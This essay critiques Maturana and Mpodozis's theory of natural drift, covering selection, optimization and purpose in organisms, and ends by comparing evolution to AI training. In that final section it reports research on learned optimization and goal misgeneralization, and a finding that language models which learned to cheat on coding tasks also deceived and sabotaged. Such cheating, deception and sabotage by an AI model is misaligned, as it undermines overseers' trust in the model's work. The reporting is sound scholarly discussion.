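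In *Review of F. Varela, E. Thompson and E. Rosch, The Embodied Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1993) doubts that the book has made the case for a revolution. He accepts Richard Lewontin's point, on which the book relies, that organisms help to create their environments, but asks how much this matters in practice. Although living things made much of the atmosphere, for instance, a biologist can usually treat its composition as fixed because a few organisms have so little effect on it. The review is mainly about cognitive science and doesn't discuss satisficing, but Dennett's question applies there too, since calling the beetles' history satisficing would not change the calculation.

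### Selection without optimization

Selection can even make a whole population worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose that animals meet in random pairs, inherit their parent's behaviour and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. When a fraction p of them defect, cooperators average 3 − 3p and defectors 5 − 4p. Defectors do better by 2 − p, which is always positive, so they spread. The population's mean payoff is 3 − p − p², which falls from 3 to 1 as p goes from 0 to 1. Starting from 1 percent, defectors are a majority after nine generations and exceed 99 percent after thirteen.

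In 1999, Paul Turner and Lin Chao reported this pattern in a virus that infects bacteria. When many viruses shared each cell, a selfish type evolved that apparently used products made by others. It did almost twice as well as its ancestor when rare, but once it had taken over, its fitness was only 83 percent of the ancestor's. Selection could in principle drive a population to extinction this way. If mutual defectors in the example left 0.9 offspring each instead of 1, defection would still spread, and the population would then shrink by a tenth every generation.

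One can therefore reject the idea that evolution optimizes and still accept natural selection as a cause. Maturana and Mpodozis treat the two ideas as inseparable because they think modern biologists believe in a "continuous improvement" of adaptation.

Some biologists defend a form of optimization. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, Grafen argues that Darwin's main achievement was to show how mechanical processes of inheritance and reproduction can produce the appearance of design. Population genetics now describes those processes, and the mathematics of optimization describes the design by treating each organism as an agent trying to maximize something. Grafen tries to prove that the two descriptions match. For example, if every individual is already doing as well as its available strategies allow, selection should produce no expected change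 in gene frequencies. In a later paper, *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, he presents the project as a bridge between biologists who assume that selection leads to something close to optimal fitness and those who think that no useful quantity called fitness is optimized.

Simple genetics supports the sceptics. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are partly protected against malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Where malaria is common, having one copy is best, but on average only half the children of two parents with one copy each will also have exactly one. No population can therefore consist entirely of the fittest type for more than a generation. *Adaptation, fitness and the selection-optimality links* (2014) points out that Grafen's links hold even when genes and development severely restrict what can evolve, so they don't quite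 justify the assumption that selection will lead organisms to behave adaptively.

Paternotte (2020) distinguishes whether selection maximizes something from whether it produces individuals who act as if they were maximizing something. The answers can differ, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where the population's mean payoff falls even though every defector does the best it can given what the others do. The case against optimization is much stronger for populations than for individuals.

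### Lenski's bacteria

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve flasks of genetically almost identical *E. coli*, each with a little glucose. Every day his team moves 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. The team also freezes samples every 500 generations, so it can revive the ancestors and grow them in the same flask as their descendants. Relative fitness is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestors' in this competition.

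Average fitness rose by about 37 percent in the first 2,000 generations. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that after 50,000 generations the descendants were growing about 70 percent faster than the ancestor. In 2015, Lenski's team extended the record to 60,000 generations with more than 1,100 further competitions. Fitness was still rising, though more and more slowly, and the best-fitting curve had no upper limit. The populations had passed 75,000 generations by 2022, when they moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory in Texas.

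The ancestors lived and reproduced in these flasks from the first day, so by Maturana and Mpodozis's definition they were fully adapted. But if ancestors and 50,000th-generation descendants start a day in equal numbers, the descendants make up about 89 percent of the cells by the end. The researchers set up the comparison, but the cells do compete for the same glucose. This history is hard to describe without saying that the bacteria became better at living in the flasks.

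The populations did not become optimal, however, and were still improving after decades in almost constant conditions. Their improvement was also specific to the flasks, since all twelve lost the ability to grow on ribose, a sugar not present there. One population began to grow on citrate after about 31,000 generations, although citrate had been in the medium all along. When Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted that population from frozen samples, later samples evolved the ability again more readily than early ones, so the ability probably depended on earlier mutations. Maturana and Mpodozis likewise expect each change in a lineage to affect which changes can follow.

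### Spandrels and neutral mutations

Gould and Lewontin's 1979 paper begins with the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left over where rounded arches meet under a dome. Mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect designed them for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused adaptationists of a similar mistake in dividing an organism into traits, inventing a use for each, and replacing one story with another when the first fails. The tiny arms of *Tyrannosaurus* may have helped it stand up, but that would not show that they shrank for this purpose.

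Maturana and Mpodozis's account of traits without a function is compatible with Gould and Lewontin's. Any structure can persist or vary as long as it doesn't interfere with the way of living that the lineage conserves. If it later becomes necessary to that way of living, it can no longer vary freely. This is a useful caution for anyone explaining a trait by its advantages. But Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to consider more causes of evolution, and they agreed with Darwin that selection was the most important one.

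Kimura's neutral mutations provide further support. If each copy of a gene acquires them at rate u per generation, a population of N individuals produces 2Nu new ones each generation. Each has a 1 in 2N chance of spreading to the whole population, so neutral changes accumulate at rate 2Nu × 1/(2N) = u, whatever the population's size. This process doesn't optimize anything, and much DNA seems to change this way.

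But proteins change at very different speeds. Fibrinopeptides, short pieces that an animal's body cuts off and discards when its blood clots, evolve quickly. Histone H4, which helps to package DNA, differs between cows and peas at only two of its 102 positions. The usual explanation is that almost any change to histone H4 is harmful, so selection removes it. Maturana and Mpodozis would say that such changes interfere with the conserved way of living. Both descriptions fit, and neutral evolution gives no reason to prefer theirs. Kimura never doubted that selection produced adaptations in bodies and behaviour.

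### Easier lives and differential survival

Maturana and Mpodozis come close to bringing improvement back when they expect genetic change to make a way of living easier to realize, perhaps more so the longer a lineage lasts. Suppose two indigobird genotypes can both produce the same way of living, but 90 of every 100 eggs develop successfully with one genotype and only 80 with the other. If the birds are otherwise alike, the more reliable genotype will spread by ordinary natural selection from 1 percent of the population to half in about 39 generations.

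Without that difference in success, we would have no reason to expect development to become easier. Most mutations that affect development disrupt it, so if a lineage kept every genotype that could produce the way of living at least sometimes, its development would probably become less reliable over time. The trend Maturana and Mpodozis describe depends on a comparison between viable types, which they say plays no part in the process.

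Maturana and Mpodozis also treat differential survival as part of natural drift in some places and as its result in others. In their section on natural selection, they write that the diversity of life arose through "the differential survival in the realization of living", and that this is what they have called natural drift. Elsewhere they describe differential survival as something an observer sees after drift has happened. On the first account, natural drift includes much of what other biologists mean by selection, and the dispute is largely about the name. They acknowledge that someone might call natural drift the selective mechanism, but reply that this would only obscure the process.

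On Etxeberria's milder reading, Maturana and Varela accept that selection plays a role in evolution and deny only that it generates anything. As she reads them, viable organisms satisfy certain conditions but do not optimize them. She connects this view with the criticism of adaptationism, the evidence for neutral change and the growing interest in how development limits and produces variation. She quotes the biologist Pere Alberch, who wrote that selection may decide the winner of a game, but "development non-randomly selects the players". This is a good reason to study development, but selection would still determine which of the available variants succeed.

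## What does natural drift imply about goals and agents?

Maturana and Mpodozis hold that an organism's life unfolds from moment to moment without any purpose, and that nothing happens in it because of something in its future. They say the same of the whole biosphere.

A bacterium shows how such a process can look purposeful. In water with more sugar on one side, *E. coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it facing a random direction. Its receptors respond to the change in sugar level over the last few seconds. If the level is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away from it. Each tumble depends only on the bacterium's surroundings and its present state, which includes a chemical trace of the recent past, though an observer may say that it is trying to reach the sugar.

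Few biologists think that the future causes the present, but organisms can still have goals in the ordinary sense. A woman walks to a bakery because of her present intention to buy bread, not because of the future purchase. Maturana and Mpodozis's argument excludes future causes but not present states that concern the future, and they seem to need some of these states. For example, they think that habits guide evolution, and those habits depend on what organisms prefer. They also end their essay by saying that what people think about living systems now affects the course of evolution, because people act on it.

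Maturana and Mpodozis argue that evolution appears to have a direction, such as from running dinosaurs to birds, only to an observer looking back. They call the present "a result, not an attainment". This is also the standard Darwinian view, since selection depends on how well organisms do in current conditions, not on what their descendants might become.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Maturana and Mpodozis locate behaviour in the interaction between an organism and its medium, so they would attribute a bacterium's swimming towards sugar to both the bacterium and its medium. A bacterium that tumbles less when the sugar concentration rises moves towards sugar only where there is a gradient. In evenly mixed sugar water, the same internal process produces aimless wandering. They add that many different internal dynamics can produce the same behaviour, and that an organism's internal structure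 can vary far more than its behaviour.

The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, for example, makes longer runs towards food, as *E. coli* does. But food raises the activity of an enzyme in *B. subtilis* that it lowers in *E. coli*, and nobody could learn this by watching the two species swim.

It is just as hard to infer a bacterium's goal from how it swims. It might be seeking food, or just swimming towards whatever binds to certain receptors. Where only sugar binds to them, both descriptions predict the same behaviour. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use and ignores others that it uses well. The receptor description fits these results better.

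As Maturana and Mpodozis say, an observer ascribes the goal, but experiments can show that one ascription is better than another. Daniel Dennett has long argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system if doing so lets us predict what it will do. Maturana and Mpodozis go too far when they say that nobody can deduce behaviour from physiology. The chemistry of the receptors isn't enough by itself, but a biophysicist who also knows the shape of the gradient can calculate how fast a population of bacteria will move up it.

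Mpodozis is sceptical of other concepts besides goals, and says in the abstract of a talk for the American Society for Cybernetics' *Cybernetics Salons* that "function", "information" and "program" have no operational meaning in biology. Many philosophers would reply that a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping led selection to preserve hearts. That definition can be tested against evolutionary history, but Mpodozis cannot easily accept it, because it treats selection as a cause.

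### Do organisms have purposes of their own?

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela described living systems as purposeless. Varela later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) trace to Kant the custom of treating purpose in organisms as something an observer adds, and they reject it. They argue that purpose and value are real biological features, bound up with the process by which a living thing continually establishes itself as a distinct individual. On this view, sugar is good for a bacterium whether or not anyone observes it. The paper came out after Varela's death and became important to the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that grew out of *The Embodied Mind*.

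Mario Villalobos has defended Maturana's side in several papers. One of them, *Living Systems* (Villalobos and Ward 2015), responds to the enactivist philosopher Evan Thompson, who argues that sugar becomes food only in relation to a bacterium's metabolism, and that the bacterium therefore has a perspective on its world. The paper gives the example of a candle flame, which depends on oxygen and not on nitrogen, and lasts only as long as the oxygen does, yet nobody thinks that the flame values oxygen. Something can therefore depend on some parts of its surroundings and not on others without having a purpose.

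Villalobos and Ward also argue from the circular form of behaviour. What a bacterium senses affects how it moves, and how it moves affects what it senses next. They compare this loop to a circle, which, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. People see the organism as directed at its environment because they observe it from the environment's part of the loop.

The candle is the better argument. A heating system with a thermostat is also a loop, but its parts are not interchangeable. If someone opens a window, the system brings the room back to the 20°C set on the dial, but if someone turns the dial to 22°C, the room warms to match. Experiments like these show that the loop has a direction that doesn't depend on the observer's point of view. Villalobos and Ward's conclusion is fairly modest in any case, since they say that enactivists might still justify talk of purposes on other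 grounds.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, himself an enactivist, had looked for such grounds in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005). He pointed out that self-production either continues or stops. Suppose a cell dies if its energy reserve falls below 10 units. One cell has 30 units and is losing one every minute, while another has 30 and is gaining. Both are still producing themselves, so self-production alone gives no basis for saying that the first is doing worse. Di Paolo therefore added what he called adaptivity, the capacity to register whether one's state is moving towards the limit of survival or away from it, and to act accordingly.

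Maturana and Mpodozis's claim that adaptation has no degrees leaves much the same gap, but between types instead of within a single life. Adaptivity also separates the bacterium from the candle, since a flame in thinning air does nothing to find more oxygen. A thermostat responds to trends, but doing so doesn't keep it in existence. One can still refuse to call the combination of self-production and adaptivity a purpose. But an experimenter can find out whether an organism has this capacity, and it would be odd to leave it out of an account of how organisms live.

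Villalobos, Frick and Vicencio-Jimenez (2022), in *Autopoiesis, Thermodynamics, and the Natural Drift of Living Beings*, defend natural drift as an account of evolution that does not appeal to purposes. They are replying partly to the philosopher Denis Walsh, who thinks biologists can recognize the organism's role in evolution only if they treat organisms as purposive agents. They answer that natural drift already gives organisms this role through its accounts of behaviour and reproduction.

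Villalobos and colleagues also reply to Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who think that purposes appear once one considers the physics of systems that use energy to maintain themselves. They accept that the original definition of autopoiesis was too abstract and might include a candle flame. They propose that living things are bodies that keep both their chemical reactions from running down and their molecules from drifting apart. In a living cell, the reactions help maintain the container, and the container keeps the reacting molecules together. They see nothing purposive in this, because living things remain natural systems like rivers and volcanoes, which scientists explain without purposes.

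That last step is weak. Rivers don't reproduce either, but it doesn't follow that organisms, which are also natural systems, don't reproduce. Villalobos and colleagues say they are not assessing whether the arguments against purposes are sound, and they claim no new predictions. They argue that biologists can have an organism-centred theory with fewer philosophical commitments, and this works well as a reply to Walsh.

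Criticism has also come from someone who believes in purposes but thinks that autopoiesis can't explain them. García-Valdecasas, in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that some non-living chemistry, such as a set of reactions whose products speed each other up, meets the definition of autopoiesis without having any purpose. He adds that theories of this kind can't identify who or what ultimately benefits from the process. He also argues that self-organizing systems tend to use up the conditions they depend on. Convection in a pan of soup, for instance, carries heat upwards and so reduces the temperature difference that drives it. (He bases this on a principle of maximum entropy production, which physicists dispute as a general law.)

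None of this is much of a problem for Maturana and Mpodozis, who never claimed that autopoiesis produces purposes, but it is more of a problem for Weber and Varela. But García-Valdecasas's preferred alternative, teleodynamics, explains purpose by linking self-organizing processes so that each restrains the other's self-destructive tendency. This closely resembles the mutual support between reactions and container that Villalobos and colleagues describe. Villalobos and colleagues find no purpose in such a system and García-Valdecasas does, so learning more about the chemistry is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

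*Is Natural Drift a Mechanism?*, a 2022 commentary on Mpodozis's restatement of the theory, asks whether natural drift leaves room for anticipation. Experiments on *E. coli* suggest that it does, at least in simple cases. In the gut, the bacterium usually encounters lactose before maltose, another sugar. In 2009, Amir Mitchell and his colleagues reported that lactose also partly switches on the bacterium's genes for using maltose, before any maltose arrives. This response faded in populations they grew on lactose without maltose for hundreds of generations.

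*E. coli* prepares for maltose when it meets lactose because maltose regularly followed lactose in its ancestors' lives, so nothing in the future has to cause the response. Veit and Browning suggest that genes can in this sense represent the environments a lineage has encountered. Mpodozis objects to talk of representation, but he could accept the experiment. Explaining the response without comparing viable types is harder, because *E. coli* can live in the gut without preparing for maltose. Mitchell's team found that bacteria did better on maltose if they had met lactose first, which explains why selection would favour the response.

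### Agents as maximizers

Economists and AI researchers often model an agent as a maximizer of expected utility. Each possible outcome is assigned a number, its utility, and the agent chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Suppose a bird can search either a bush that has a 50 percent chance of holding eight berries or a lawn that is certain to have three. If utility is the number of berries, the bush is worth 4 and the lawn 3, so the bird should choose the bush. If utility is the square root of that number, the bush is worth 1.41 and the lawn 1.73, so it should choose the lawn.

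In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. The theorem doesn't specify what happens inside the agent. Maturana and Mpodozis don't discuss it, but their view of behaviour suggests treating the utilities as an observer's summary of the agent's choices. Such a summary can be uninformative. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever a stone does and 0 to everything else, the stone is a perfect maximizer. The summary becomes informative when the same utilities also predict choices in new situations.

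*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and his colleagues, defines an optimizer more strictly, as a system that searches internally through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. On this definition, behaviour alone can't show that a system is an optimizer, which is close to what Maturana and Mpodozis say about behaviour and internal dynamics.

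Hubinger and his colleagues then compared evolution with the training of AI systems. Selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who want food, friendship and sex, and who often use contraception. Training might likewise produce a system that searches for something other than what its designers measured. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the same comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They gave the example of the human taste for sweetness, which once led people to energy-rich food and now leads them to calorie-free sweeteners. In a review that year, the philosopher William MacAskill replied that AI developers can try to make their systems behave well in unfamiliar conditions, whereas evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would pursue fitness in such conditions.

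Maturana and Mpodozis's essay is about living systems and doesn't mention machine learning, so applying it to this dispute is an inference. Their account does support the point that a product need not pursue the criterion that shaped it. In their view there was no criterion, and human ancestors only had to live in ways that led to more human beings. But the point holds equally well if selection shaped human desires, as most biologists believe.

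A small calculation shows how it can hold in training too. Suppose a program computes *ax* + *by*, *x* and *y* are both 1 in every training example, and the right answer is always 3. The loss, a measure of error, is then (*a* + *b* − 3)². Training repeatedly adjusts *a* and *b* in proportion to the slope of the loss. The slope is the same for both, so they change by equal amounts and the difference between them never changes. A program that starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 ends with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, while one that starts with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 ends with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. Both are correct on every training example, but if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 1.

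Larger systems behave in similar ways. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and his colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of each level. When they moved the coin after training, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It made this mistake much less often if they had moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, which gives some support to MacAskill's reply. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that language models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive and sabotage in other settings. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

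Natural drift is a poor description of the training itself. In the small program, the loss starts at 4. A typical small adjustment changes *a* and *b* to 1.4 and 0.4, and the loss falls to 1.44. Both versions run, so both are "viable", but training replaces the first with the second because the second has a lower loss. A programmer chose that measure, and a computer calculates it at every step. Maturana and Mpodozis deny that any comparison between viable organisms drives evolution. Even on the standard account of evolution, nobody defines fitness in advance, and nothing in nature calculates it.

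Structural determinism applies to training, as Maturana thinks it does to every system. A training example triggers a change that depends on the program's current numbers and its rule for adjusting them. But a programmer wrote that rule to reduce the loss, so structural determinism is no reason to call training aimless.

A trained program is not alive in Maturana and Mpodozis's sense either. They say that molecular systems may be the only autopoietic ones, because the parts of other supposed examples need outside support to function. If Weber and Varela are right to base purposes on self-production, such a program has no purposes of its own, and nothing is good or bad for it. It could still be an optimizer as Hubinger and his colleagues define the word, since a system can search for outcomes that score well even if those outcomes don't matter to it.
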